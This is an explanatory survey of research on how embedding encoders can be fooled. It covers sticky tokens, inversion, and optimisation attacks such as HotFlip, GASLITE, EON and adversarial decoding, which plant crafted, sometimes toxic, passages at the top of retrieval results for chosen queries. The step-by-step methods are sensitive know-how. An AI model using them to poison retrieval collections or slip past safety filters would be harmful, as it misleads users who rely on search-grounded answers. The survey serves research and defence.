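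In *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces*, Yüksel describes competing in a contest to guess instructions, where each guess was scored by the cube of the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the true instruction. If the true instruction was "Convert this text into a sea shanty", the guess "Convert this text into a song" scored 0.638 and "Make this text better" scored 0.621. These scores correspond to cosines of about 0.86 and 0.85, so a guess that had nothing to do with songs did almost as well as one that did.

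Vague guesses score well because they are fairly close to everything. If m is the average of all the instruction vectors, a guess with vector x has an average cosine of x·m with them, which is highest when x points in the same direction as m. The best guess for someone who knows nothing about an item is therefore the text closest to the average (cubing the cosine changes this only slightly).

The contestant who kept the notes reports in *Solution Summary* that submitting one generic sentence for every item scored 0.63. A combination of four fine-tuned language models, which tried to guess the instructions, scored 0.64. Adding the generic sentence to their guesses raised the score to 0.66.

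Yüksel wondered whether the best text had to be a sentence, and wrote a program that picked tokens one at a time to raise the average similarity. It produced a nonsensical string that scored higher on average than any natural instruction. Yüksel finished 11th out of more than 2,000 competitors. The string contained "lucrarea", which is Romanian for "the work". Yüksel's search was deliberate, but nobody had trained sentence-t5-base to treat a Romanian noun as similar to English writing instructions.

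### Sticky tokens

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, took pairs of Wikipedia sentences and repeatedly added the word "lucrarea" to one sentence in each pair. Whatever the sentences were about, their similarity moved towards about 0.8, which is also the average similarity between the vectors of individual tokens in this encoder. Adding the word therefore makes pairs that start below 0.8 more similar, but can make pairs that start above it less similar. Adding "and" had a much smaller effect.

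They call a token t sticky if, for any two sentences s₁ and s₂,

$$|\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,I(s_2,t,n))-u|\le\epsilon$$

Here I(s₂, t, n) is the second sentence with n copies of the token inserted, u is the average similarity between token vectors, and ε is the permitted deviation, which Chen and colleagues set separately for each encoder. The condition must hold whether the copies go at the start, at the end or in random places.

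Nobody can test every pair of sentences, so their detector takes a shortcut:

1. It keeps only sentence pairs whose similarity is below u, where a sticky token should cause a clear rise.
2. It removes tokens that don't correspond to readable text or that the tokenizer can never produce from text.
3. It inserts eight copies of each remaining token into five sampled pairs. Tokens get a high score for raising similarity often and by a lot, and a lower one if they sometimes reduce it or already resemble the sentence. The top 2% go on a shortlist.
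4. It tests the shortlisted tokens against the definition on all the pairs kept in the first step.

The detector found 868 sticky tokens in 40 model checkpoints (saved versions of models), with between 2 and 103 in each. Larger models did not consistently have fewer. About 7% of the tokens were control markers, such as the one that signals the end of a text, and about 22% contained characters from outside the English alphabet. But ordinary words can be sticky too: the list for e5-base includes "carpet" and "human".

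To measure the damage, Chen and colleagues inserted sticky tokens into the texts of standard benchmarks and, as a control, did the same with ordinary tokens. These are some of the retrieval scores, where higher is better:

| Encoder and collection | Original text | Ordinary tokens added | Sticky tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-base, NFCorpus | 28.64 | 28.48 | 13.65 |
| sentence-t5-base, SciFact | 45.76 | 44.58 | 26.76 |
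| instructor-base, SciFact | 57.88 | 57.70 | 43.47 |
| UAE-Large-V1, SciFact | 73.91 | 74.51 | 72.63 |
| e5-base, NFCorpus | 37.09 | 37.15 | 37.01 |

The 52% fall in the first row is close to a worst case. On average, sticky tokens lowered scores by only 2.23 points more than ordinary tokens did, and some encoders' scores barely changed, so a token can evidently meet the definition of a sticky token without doing much harm.

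The cause is still uncertain. In sentence-t5-base, sticky tokens received unusually high attention weights from other tokens in the sentence. These weights determine how much one token's vector influences another's, and the difference between sticky and ordinary tokens grew in the later layers. This explains how a sticky token can outweigh the rest of a sentence, but not why "lucrarea" became sticky. Chen and colleagues suspect limited training on non-English text, but that would not account for "carpet", an English word.

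Ordinary writing rarely repeats a stray token eight times, so accidental damage is more likely in messy collections, such as scraped pages full of leftover formatting codes.

### Can two different token sequences get the same vector?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different token sequences almost never get identical vectors in decoder-only language models, the type that processes text from left to right and powers most chatbots. This holds even though individual operations in the network discard information. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Here the input is a sequence of tokens and the output is the network's vector for the last token.

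The proof starts with two different sequences, s and s′. Let θ stand for all the network's weights and r(s; θ) for the resulting vector, and define

$$h(\theta)=|r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)|^2$$

The sequences collide when h is zero. The network's operations are all real-analytic, an especially strong form of smoothness, so h is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates s from s′, so h is not zero everywhere. Developers start training from random weights, which have zero probability of landing in that set.

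Training then changes the weights, but a step of gradient descent can't map a region that has volume into a set that has none, so the probability of a collision stays at zero after any finite number of steps. A model's length limit allows only finitely many sequences, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

The experimental results match the proof. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 texts through six language models and compared about 5 billion pairs of vectors in each. They counted a collision when two vectors were less than 0.000001 apart, and found none. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.620 apart. They also took the ten texts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs to compare per model, and again they found no collisions.

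Exact collisions can still occur in a working search system. The theorem covers only what happens after tokenization, so "Polish furniture" and "polish furniture" still collide if the tokenizer turns them into the same tokens. It also doesn't directly cover encoders that process text in both directions and average the token vectors, though a similar argument may well apply to them.

Rounding is another exception. Some search systems save space by rounding each entry of a vector to a single bit. MiniLM's 384 entries then allow at most 2³⁸⁴ different vectors. Its vocabulary of 30,522 tokens allows more than 2³⁸⁴ sequences of 26 tokens, so some of those sequences must share a vector.

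### Why near collisions are plentiful

The theorem guarantees only that two vectors are not identical. The Fulbright sentence and its negation have a cosine of 0.98, so their vectors are 0.2 apart when scaled to length one. That is 200,000 times Nikolaou and colleagues' threshold for a collision, yet many systems would treat the two sentences as the same. The minimum distance of 0.620 in Llama also doesn't show that the texts were far apart in the sense that matters for search, because these vectors are not scaled to length one. If two of them had a length of 100, a distance of 0.620 would mean a cosine of 0.99998.

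The number of entries in a vector also limits how many texts an encoder can keep well apart. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) derived a version of this limit for search results in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. They asked how many entries, d, the vectors need so that every set of k documents out of n is the top k for some query. Each query must score every document in its set at least 2γ above every document outside it. The designer chooses the margin γ.

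Take two different sets of k documents. The first contains some document i that the second lacks, and the second contains some document j that the first lacks. The query for the first set scores i above j by at least 2γ, and the query for the second scores j above i by at least 2γ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, two queries that disagree this much must have vectors at least 2γ apart. We can therefore draw a ball of radius γ around every query vector without any of the balls overlapping. All of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, and volume in d dimensions grows with the dth power of the radius, so

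$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

The left side is the number of possible sets. With a score gap of 0.2 and a million documents, the vectors need at least 52 entries to allow every possible top 10, 425 to allow every possible top 100 and 3,296 to allow every possible top 1,000. Many encoders produce vectors with 768 or 1,024 entries.

These are minimums, and the true requirement is higher. Weller and colleagues also optimised the vectors directly, without an encoder, and no encoder could do better than this. For every pair of 100 documents to be the top 2 results for some query, the formula gives a minimum of 4 entries per vector, but the optimised vectors needed more than 18. Extrapolating from small cases, the researchers estimated that 1,024 entries would be enough for every pair from about 4 million documents.

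The limit can look even stricter without a required gap. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) cites a proof that vectors with d entries can't separate every possible set of relevant documents once a collection has more than d + 1 documents. Nearly every real collection is larger than that, but search still works because nobody asks for most of the possible sets.

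A lack of dimensions is therefore a poor explanation for most everyday failures. Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT from simple statements about what people like ("Jon likes apples") and questions about who likes a given thing. The questions cover every pair from a small group of documents, and leading encoders did badly on them. But if vectors with about 20 entries can handle every pair from 100 documents, an encoder with thousands of entries probably fails for some other reason, such as its training.

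The ball argument also shows that near collisions must exist. In d dimensions, at most 11ᵈ vectors of length one can all be at least 0.2 apart, so that no two have a cosine above 0.98. For MiniLM, which has 384 dimensions, this limit is 11³⁸⁴. There are more possible sequences of 90 tokens than that, so some pairs must have vectors with a cosine above 0.98.

Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish. If a writer had ten sensible choices for each token, the sensible texts would not outnumber the available places until they were about 400 tokens long. So lack of space does not force a short instruction to collide with its negation. An encoder could keep them apart, but training has not made it do so. The gibberish still matters because an attacker can use it.

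### Recovering a text from its vector

Some programs can work out a text from its embedding, which might suggest that no other text could have nearly the same embedding. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) introduced one called vec2text. One model makes a first guess at the text from the target vector alone. The program then embeds the guess with the encoder that produced the target vector. A second model takes the guess, its vector and the target vector and writes a better guess, which the program embeds and corrects in the same way.

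In its strongest setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) applied the method to commercial encoders and warns against comparing its results directly with that figure, because the data and settings differed.

The less successful runs are more useful for understanding collisions. On 32-token Wikipedia passages, the first corrected guesses had an average cosine of 0.96 with the target vector, but none matched the original text exactly. After 20 rounds the average cosine was 0.99, but only 40.2% matched exactly. The rest were different texts, usually with nearly the right vector. Most were probably close variants of the original, since the guesses shared nearly all their words with it, but even a close variant can have a wrong name or number.

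In principle, injectivity makes it possible to recover the exact text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that there is exactly one correct answer, but that computing it is difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that recovered 20-token texts perfectly in an average of 28 seconds. It works out the text one token at a time, so it needs the network's vector for every token. An embedding is a single vector, and they left efficient recovery from one to future work.

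Successful inversion doesn't rule out crafted matches either. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) defines inversion as producing a text approximately equal to the original. Inversion models learn from ordinary writing, so when several texts have nearly the target vector, the models tend to produce the most natural-looking one, which is usually the original. Their success shows that two ordinary texts rarely have nearly the same vector by chance unless they are worded alike, but it provides very little evidence of how many strange texts also have nearly that vector. Gupta and colleagues' meaningless strings, which kept most of the original search results, are examples of such texts.

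An attacker can use much the same procedure as vec2text, but only needs to find a text whose vector is close enough to the target vector, not the original text.

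## How is a text made to match a chosen vector?

Finding such a text is an optimisation problem. The attacker decides which texts are acceptable and looks for the one whose vector is most similar to the target. Let v be the target vector, E(x) the encoder's vector for a text x, and p a message that the text must contain. The attacker wants the trigger

$$t^*=\arg\max_{t\in T}\ \cos\bigl(E(p\oplus t),\,v\bigr)$$

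where ⊕ joins two texts and T is the set of acceptable triggers. T might contain every sequence of 100 tokens, or only sequences that read like English. To get a passage into the results for one known search query, the attacker embeds the query and uses its vector as v.

Nobody can try every text. MiniLM's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens allows about 7 × 10⁴⁴ ten-token triggers. Embedding them all at a billion per second would take more than a billion billion times the age of the universe.

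Training a neural network changes its weights in many tiny steps, each of which improves the result slightly. Text can't be changed this gradually, because no token lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". An attacker therefore needs a way to pick a few promising changes from millions of possible ones.

### A two-token example

In a toy example, an encoder gives each token a vector of two numbers and embeds a text by averaging them. The target is (1, 0), and the current trigger has two tokens with the vectors (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.3, 0.9), which has a cosine of 0.32 with the target. Replacing the first token with one whose vector is (0.8, −0.6) changes the average to (0.7, 0.1) and raises the cosine to 0.99.

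On their own, the two remaining tokens have cosines of only 0.8 and 0.6 with the target, but one points above it and the other below, so their errors mostly cancel. This helps explain why crafted triggers often look like lists of unrelated words. A token can be useful because it corrects the others' errors, whatever it means by itself. In a real encoder, the tokens also change each other's vectors, so the best choice for one position depends on all the others.

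That dependence can make a search that changes one token at a time stop before it finds the best text. Suppose the target is (1, 0) and both tokens have the vector (0.96, 0.28), which gives a cosine of 0.96. The only alternatives are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Using one of each would give a cosine of exactly 1, but replacing one token lowers the cosine to 0.82 or 0.95, so a search that accepts only improvements stops at 0.96. A long trigger and a large vocabulary give the search many more chances to improve, but no practical method guarantees the best text.

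### Mixing words, then choosing them

Song and colleagues made small steps possible by temporarily allowing mixtures of words. For each position in the text, their search stores one number z for every word in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$c_w=\frac{e^{z_w/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

The model then receives an average of all the word vectors, weighted by these probabilities, instead of a single word's vector. The setting τ controls how mixed the average is. When τ is close to zero, nearly all the probability goes to one word. Since the probabilities can change by any amount, however small, the search can calculate which adjustments raise the similarity and make them step by step.

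A mixture of words can match a target vector that no single word matches. In the two-number encoder, an equal mixture of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) is (0.7, 0.1), which has a cosine of 0.99 with the target. But an attacker has to publish real words, and the better of these two has a cosine of only 0.8. Taking the most probable word at every position can therefore lose much of the gain from mixing.

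Song and colleagues instead choose the words with beam search, which builds a text from left to right while keeping several partial versions. At each position, the search extends each version with the most probable words, leaving mixtures in later positions. It scores each combination and keeps the best few. If the finished text could still be improved, the search turns its words back into mixtures, with most of the probability on the chosen words, and starts again.

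On the response-suggestion model that embeds the two texts separately, the crafted replies scored 23.79 on average and the correct replies 17.14. Song and colleagues also tried a simpler search that only swapped words. Its replies ranked first 78.5% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the full method. In document retrieval, the simpler search never got an irrelevant article into the top ten, while the full method did so about half the time.

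### Estimating the effect of a swap

The simpler search was a version of HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced in 2018 to make text classifiers give wrong answers. HotFlip works with real tokens throughout. It estimates how much each possible swap would raise the similarity S, using the gradient, which measures how quickly S changes as each number in a token's vector changes. If eᵢ is the vector of the token now at position i and e_w is the vector of a possible replacement, then

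$$\Delta S\approx (e_w-e_i)\cdot\nabla_{e_i}S$$

A single calculation gives the gradient for every position. A 100-token trigger for MiniLM has about 3 million possible single-token swaps, and the formula can rank them all without embedding any of the resulting texts. The attacker then embeds only the most promising texts and keeps the best.

In the first toy example, the gradient for the token (0, 1) is about (0.47, −0.16). Changing that token to (0.8, −0.6) adds 0.8 to its first number and subtracts 1.6 from its second, so the estimated rise in cosine is 0.8 × 0.47 + 1.6 × 0.16, or about 0.63. The true rise is 0.67. For a token with the vector (1, 0), which points straight at the target, the estimate is also 0.63, but the swap gives a cosine of only 0.89, a rise of 0.58. The attacker therefore has to embed both texts to learn which swap is better. The estimates are off because the formula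 is accurate only for tiny changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one.

Ben-Tov and Sharif built their attack, GASLITE, on the same formula. It starts with ordinary text from GPT-2, a small language model, and repeats these steps:

1. Make copies of the trigger, each with one randomly chosen token changed, and average the gradients calculated from all the copies.
2. Choose several positions at random.
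3. At one of those positions, use the averaged gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, and add the current token to the list.
4. Write out each candidate trigger as text, tokenize it again, and discard it if the tokens have changed.
5. Embed the remaining candidates, keep the best one, and return to step 3 for the next chosen position.

Averaging gradients over many similar texts helps because the gradient at a single text can be misleading about a change as large as a token swap. Changing several tokens per round saves time because the same set of gradients is used for all of them. But GASLITE could still get stuck at a similarity of 0.96 in the toy example, because it never accepts a swap that lowers the similarity.

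Step 4 deals with a practical problem that earlier attacks did not address. The search works with tokens, but an attacker can normally add only text to a collection. Suppose the search chooses the token "un" followed by "able". The attacker would add the text "unable", which the tokenizer may well treat as a single token. The encoder would then process a different trigger from the one the search optimised.

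To see how much each part contributed, Ben-Tov and Sharif removed them one at a time. They attacked E5 with a single passage aimed at the average vector of a set of queries about Harry Potter, and counted how many of those queries returned the passage in the top ten:

| Version of the attack | Cosine with the target | Queries with the passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Full GASLITE | 0.975 | 84.6% |
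| One swap per round | 0.973 | 80.7% |
| No check on re-tokenization | 0.971 | 74.4% |
| No averaging of gradients | 0.966 | 71.2% |

E5's cosine scores fall within a narrow range, so a drop of only 0.009 lowered the attacker's result by 13 percentage points. Given the same 4,000 seconds of computing time, GASLITE also reached a higher similarity than GCG and ARCA, two related search methods researchers developed to make chatbots break their rules.

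The trigger's position makes little difference. In a separate comparison on three subjects, the average cosine was between 0.971 and 0.973 whether the trigger came before, after or in the middle of the malicious message. Runs that started from a row of exclamation marks also did about as well as runs that started from fluent text, which suggests that many different triggers come close to the same target.

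### One query and one passage

The easiest task for an attacker is to match one query whose exact wording they know. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this with 50 real search queries and nine encoders. For each query, they added one passage to a collection of 8.8 million. The passage was a toxic statement followed by a trigger of about 100 tokens.

GASLITE's passage ranked first for every query under all nine encoders. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared GASLITE with keyword stuffing (pasting the query after the toxic statement) and with Zhong and colleagues' 2023 HotFlip-based attack. The table shows how often each method's passage ranked first under the five encoders that use cosine, with the average cosine between passage and query in brackets.

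| Encoder | Keyword stuffing | 2023 attack | GASLITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 27% (0.881) | 33% (0.841) | 100% (0.971) |
| MiniLM | 10% (0.618) | 100% (0.959) | 100% (0.974) |
| GTR-T5 | 29% (0.785) | 10% (0.713) | 100% (0.957) |
| all-mpnet | 6% (0.601) | 94% (0.910) | 100% (0.955) |
| Arctic | 84% (0.635) | 100% (0.733) | 100% (0.832) |

The 2023 attack did worse than simple stuffing on GTR-T5, and Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute its weak results mainly to the tokenization problem. A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is secure when a better search might succeed. A study that had tested only this attack might have concluded that GTR-T5 was fairly secure.

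A text doesn't need an almost identical vector to rank first. Under Arctic, GASLITE reached an average cosine of only 0.832, but even stuffed passages, which averaged 0.635, usually ranked first, so the genuine passages must usually have scored lower still. Under E5, stuffed passages averaged 0.881, but genuine passages usually scored even higher.

The other four encoders rank by dot product, so an attacker can also raise a passage's score by making its vector longer, without pointing it any closer to the query. This means a crafted passage can score higher against a query than the query scores against itself, which is impossible under cosine. One test query asked for the name of the horse belonging to Hopalong Cassidy, a fictional cowboy. Under Contriever-MS, a dot-product encoder, the passage that correctly named the horse scored 1.97, the query scored 2.36 against itself, and the crafted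 passage, which began with an insult to disabled people, scored 4.29.

GASLITE's triggers can reuse the query's words, and the trigger for this query contained "cassidy" and "horse". The passages are irrelevant because they carry the attacker's message instead of answering the query, but they aren't entirely unrelated to it. This makes the test easier than Song and colleagues' experiments, which excluded the target's content words.

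Newer encoders built from language models were little better at resisting the attack. With Stella and Qwen3-Embedding, GASLITE's passage was always in the top ten and ranked first 96% of the time. On Qwen3-Embedding, a passage with the query pasted in did slightly better, ranking first 98% of the time, so an attacker who knows the exact query may not need an optimised trigger. Pasting text takes almost no time, whereas GASLITE took around 55 minutes per passage for E5 on a single consumer graphics card. Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that stopping early would often be enough.

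### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can't calculate gradients can guess instead. Gupta and colleagues call their version of this Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON). It produces the meaningless strings that kept many of the original search results in the tests described earlier.

Each string has 64 symbols separated by spaces, and each symbol is one or two ordinary characters. The search replaces a randomly chosen symbol with another, embeds the new string, and keeps the change only if the cosine with the original query's vector rises. It uses only this cosine and has no access to the stored items, their scores or the original query's results. Matching the query's vector is enough because two texts with nearly the same vector must get similar scores against every item.

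A further rule prevents the string from containing any query word of three or more characters. It has no effect in the standard design, because two-character symbols separated by spaces can't form such a word. Fragments could still suggest the query's words, as "fl" might for "flight". Symbol length affects how often the string keeps the original top result. With the BGE-base encoder on CLINC150, which tests matching requests to intents, the rate was 42.8% for single characters, 89.1% for the standard mixture and 95.2% for three-character symbols. Longer symbols give the search more options, and some are real words, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from meaning.

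The search is also quick. On CLINC150, the strings kept 68.3% of the original top results after 2,000 guesses per query, 83.9% after 10,000 and 89.1% after the full 50,000. The full search took an average of about 5 to 15 seconds per query on a powerful data-centre processor, depending on the encoder. GASLITE's running time isn't directly comparable, because it ran on slower hardware and its triggers had to outweigh a fixed message.

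Access to gradients didn't help. Gupta and colleagues gave a HotFlip-style search the same symbols and goal and a matching number of evaluations, and it did worse in all eight comparisons. On CLINC150 with BGE-base, it kept 75.8% of the top results. This is probably because the set of symbols is small. With fewer than 900 symbols and 64 positions, a string has fewer than 58,000 possible single changes, so random guesses have a fair chance of finding a good one. Gradients should help more when there are millions of possible swaps. The comparison also used a basic form of HotFlip, so it doesn't show that random guessing would beat GASLITE.

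### Where the match holds

EON's success varied widely between tasks. The last two columns of this table show how often the original query's top result also ranked first, or in the top five, for the replacement string.

| Task and benchmark | Encoder | Average cosine with the query | Still first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a request to an intent (CLINC150) | BGE-base | 0.852 | 89.1% | 99.2% |
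| Choosing a software tool (BFCL) | Qwen3-Embedding | 0.915 | 82.4% | 99.1% |
| Finding a scientific document (SciFact) | BGE-base | 0.826 | 53.0% | 80.2% |
| Finding a past conversation (LongMemEval) | Qwen3-Embedding | 0.793 | 37.7% | 64.7% |
| Finding a medical document (NFCorpus) | BGE-base | 0.810 | 30.3% | 56.1% |
| Finding an image from a caption (COCO) | CLIP | 0.649 | 15.4% | 40.1% |

Part of the difference comes from the collections. The three results for BGE-base have similar average cosines, between 0.810 and 0.852, but the share of top results kept ranges from 30.3% to 89.1%. Intents are usually quite distinct, so the right one can lead by a wide margin. A medical collection may contain several documents on the same question with almost equal scores, so a slight change in the query's vector can reorder them. CLIP probably has the same problem with photographs that fit the same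 caption. Even with the original captions, it ranked the correct image first only 43.4% of the time.

Encoders differ in how high they score unrelated texts, so a higher cosine doesn't always mean a better match. E5-large-v2's strings averaged a cosine of 0.885 on CLINC150, higher than BGE-base's 0.852, but kept only 67.0% of the top results. GTE-large's strings averaged 0.891 and kept 53.2%.

Larger encoders were no safer. On CLINC150, optimised strings kept 82.7% of the top results for the Qwen3 encoder with 0.6 billion parameters, 90.6% for the 4-billion version and 92.6% for the 8-billion version. ColBERTv2's different design was safer. It stores a vector for every token and compares texts token by token, and strings optimised against it kept only 23.0% of the top results.

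Across the four benchmarks and three encoders in this control, random strings of the same symbols kept the original top result at most 2.6% of the time, and never on SciFact. The effect of shuffling an optimised string depended on the encoder. On CLINC150, shuffling cut the share of top results kept from 82.7% to 8.7% with Qwen3-Embedding, but only from 90.1% to 42.3% with Jina v5 Nano. For Jina, then, a good part of the effect comes from which symbols the string contains, even when they are in the wrong order.

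The strings also transferred badly between encoders. On CLINC150, those made for BGE-base kept only 18.7% of the top results when the search used Jina, and 8.5% with Qwen3-Embedding. Strings made for Qwen3-Embedding kept 2.3% with BGE-base. Ben-Tov and Sharif found a similar pattern with GASLITE, whose passages mostly transferred between related encoders, such as E5 and Arctic, a model built on E5. Independently trained encoders evidently have different weaknesses, so an attacker needs to know which encoder the system uses, or at least its family. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could prepare strings for several popular encoders and try each in turn.

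The same approach works on images. The search started from a blank white picture and changed individual colour values until the picture's vector resembled a photograph's. With the image encoder DINOv3, the average cosine reached only 0.508, but the photograph's top match still ranked first 37.3% of the time. Gupta and colleagues also found that safety filters for harmful requests usually let through meaningless strings that retrieved the same kind of material as those requests.

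### The price of fluency

An attacker who wants a trigger to look natural can use only a subset of the possible texts, so the best match can't be closer to the target than the best match without that restriction. If a writer has ten sensible choices for each token, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sensible triggers of 100 tokens, compared with about 10⁴⁴⁸ triggers of any kind for MiniLM. The smaller set is still so large that some of its triggers may be close enough to the target.

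Song and colleagues added the verdict of a language model to the quantity that the search maximises:

$$(1-\beta)\,S(x,c)+\beta\,\log P(c)$$

S(x, c) is the similarity between the target text x and the crafted text c, and P(c) is the probability that the language model assigns to c. The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets how much fluency counts in the combined score. To produce the most natural texts, the language model writes one word at a time. Before each word, the search shifts the model's word probabilities slightly towards words that raise the similarity, then ranks the most likely candidates by the combined score.

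Making the text natural need not weaken the attack much if the unconstrained text scores far higher than necessary. In response suggestion, the natural replies averaged 22.15, below the 23.79 of the unconstrained ones but well above the 17.14 of the correct replies. On a second paraphrase dataset, fluency lowered the average similarity score from 0.93 to 0.78, still well above the 0.5 threshold for counting as a paraphrase. The success rate was 98.6%, slightly higher than the 97.8% for unconstrained text. The margin was smaller in document retrieval, and the natural texts did much worse there.

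A text can be probable according to a language model and still be unreadable. Language models often assign a high probability to repetitions of common words, and one of Song and colleagues' methods exploited this by filling part of the text with words like "of" and "to". The results had a lower perplexity, meaning that the language model assigned them a higher probability, but they made even less sense to a person.

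A gradient-based search can calculate how one swap affects both similarity and fluency only if the encoder and the language model use the same tokens, and they often don't. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore trained a new copy of GPT-2 with BERT's tokenizer. Their fluent version of GASLITE subtracts a penalty for high perplexity and considers only tokens that GPT-2 finds likely. This version kept most of the original attack's success against E5, although a heavier penalty lowered the similarity. The published samples contain recognisable sentences that don't form a coherent passage. One sample about mortgages moves from customer service to town leaders to a brand name for financial products.

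Searches without gradients avoid the problem of mismatched tokens because they can turn each candidate into text and pass it to any model. *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024) uses such a search to optimise readability directly. A language model proposes ways to continue the attacker's message, one token at a time, and beam search keeps the continuations with the best scores. The score combines the text's cosine similarity to the target with its readability, which is measured by asking a language model whether the text is readable and comparing how strongly it favours "yes" over "no". The search needs only the encoder's output, so it can also work through a commercial interface. It took under two minutes per text on one graphics processor.

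Zhang and colleagues' comparison with BEAST, an earlier beam-search method that produces low-perplexity text, shows why the extra question matters. They asked GPT-4o to rate texts for readability and set the cutoff to reject 80% of each method's crafted texts. For BEAST, that cutoff rejected none of the genuine passages, so GPT-4o could easily tell them from the crafted texts. For adversarial decoding, it also rejected 63.3% of the genuine passages. When the researchers used perplexity instead, the rates were much closer, at 13.3% and 16.7%. The search and the test used different language models, which makes it less likely that the texts scored well merely because they were tuned to one model. But the search aimed for readability, and a readable text can still be false or fail to answer anyone's question.

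*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports another attack whose texts have perplexities close to those of genuine documents. In its test on Quora questions, HotFlip's texts also reached high similarity, but they were extremely disorganised and easy to detect by their perplexity. When tokens were replaced at random, similarity fell sharply after only a few replacements. The results for the paper's attack support the case that fluent collisions are possible, though low perplexity alone doesn't establish that people would find the texts readable.

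The same kind of search can help recover a text from its vector. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) adapts adversarial decoding by having a language model write from an open-ended prompt and keeping the continuations whose vectors are most similar to the target. The program then repeats the search from the best sentences. This produces a sentence whose vector has a high cosine similarity to the target, but another model must then correct the wording to recover the original.

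## Can one text match many queries at once?

An attacker rarely knows the exact words people will type. Someone spreading a rumour about a public figure needs one text, with one vector, to be retrieved for many questions about that person, including questions the attacker has never seen.

### Aiming at the average

A crafted text gets into the top k results for a query if it scores higher than the passage now in place k. The attacker would like this to happen for as many queries as possible, but Ben-Tov and Sharif assume an attacker who can't read the collection and so doesn't know which scores to beat. Their attacker instead maximises the average similarity to a sample of n queries. If the queries have vectors q₁ to qₙ and the crafted text has the vector p, all of length one, this average is

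$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\cdot p=\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\Bigr)\cdot p=m\cdot p$$

where m is the average of the query vectors. The attacker can therefore replace the whole sample with the single target m and run the same token search as for one query. Once the attacker has computed m, each step of the search costs the same for ten thousand queries as for one.

As with the vague guesses in the Kaggle contest, the best possible p points in the same direction as m. Its average cosine with the queries is then |m|, the length of m, which is greater when the queries are more alike. |m| is the square root of the average cosine between two queries. If that average is 0.25, no text can have an average cosine above 0.5 with the queries. If it is 0.81, the limit is 0.9.

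But a high average similarity doesn't guarantee a place in the results. Suppose two queries have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the best genuine passage for each scores 0.8. A text halfway between them scores 0.71 with both, so it ranks below the best passage for each query, while a text aimed at one query could outrank the best passage for that query. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests on single subjects, the average similarity and the share of queries reached rose together during the search, so the shortcut works well when the queries are fairly alike.

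### Sharing the queries among several texts

An attacker who can add two texts could match both queries in that example exactly. With thousands of queries, the attacker has to decide which text should cover which queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best division is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

The attacker instead groups the queries with k-means clustering. The algorithm starts with one centre for each text to be added, assigns each query to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. The attacker then crafts one text to match each group's average. K-means suits the attack because it is designed to find tight groups, which have long average vectors. The length of a group's average vector is the highest average cosine that one text can reach with that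 group.

In simulations, k-means generally did better than the other methods tested. One alternative repeatedly picked the vector that would reach the most remaining queries. It beat k-means by about half a percentage point on some encoders when the attacker could add fewer than 100 texts, but to use it the attacker must know how genuine passages score.

### The 2023 results

*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) had already used both the average and k-means. Its attack is the 2023 one from the single-query comparison, here with 50-token passages. The table shows how often at least one of these passages reached the top 20 for unseen queries from Natural Questions, a set of general questions with a collection of 2.6 million passages.

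| Encoder | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever-MS | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 passages, the attack reached at least half of the queries on every encoder. Contriever, which was trained without labelled question-answer pairs, was unusually vulnerable. Contriever-MS is the same encoder after further training on MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries and 8.8 million passages.

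Fifty passages crafted from Natural Questions also reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions in a finance collection. But Zhong and colleagues ran that test only on Contriever, so it provides little evidence about other encoders. Most of their passages carried no message. When each passage had to begin with a false claim about the government, ten passages reached 59.6% of queries on Contriever, compared with 98.1% without that requirement.

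### One subject, then any subject

Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the experiment with GASLITE on MS MARCO. They chose eight subjects, including Harry Potter, vaccines and mortgages, with between 116 and 494 real queries each, and again held out half of each subject's queries for testing. Every passage they crafted began with a fixed negative statement about the subject.

In a harder version, the attacker had 25,000 queries on many subjects and tried to craft passages that would rank highly for about 7,000 other queries. The table shows the share of those other queries for which a crafted passage reached the top ten.

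| Encoder | Score | One subject, 1 passage | One subject, 10 passages | Any subject, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
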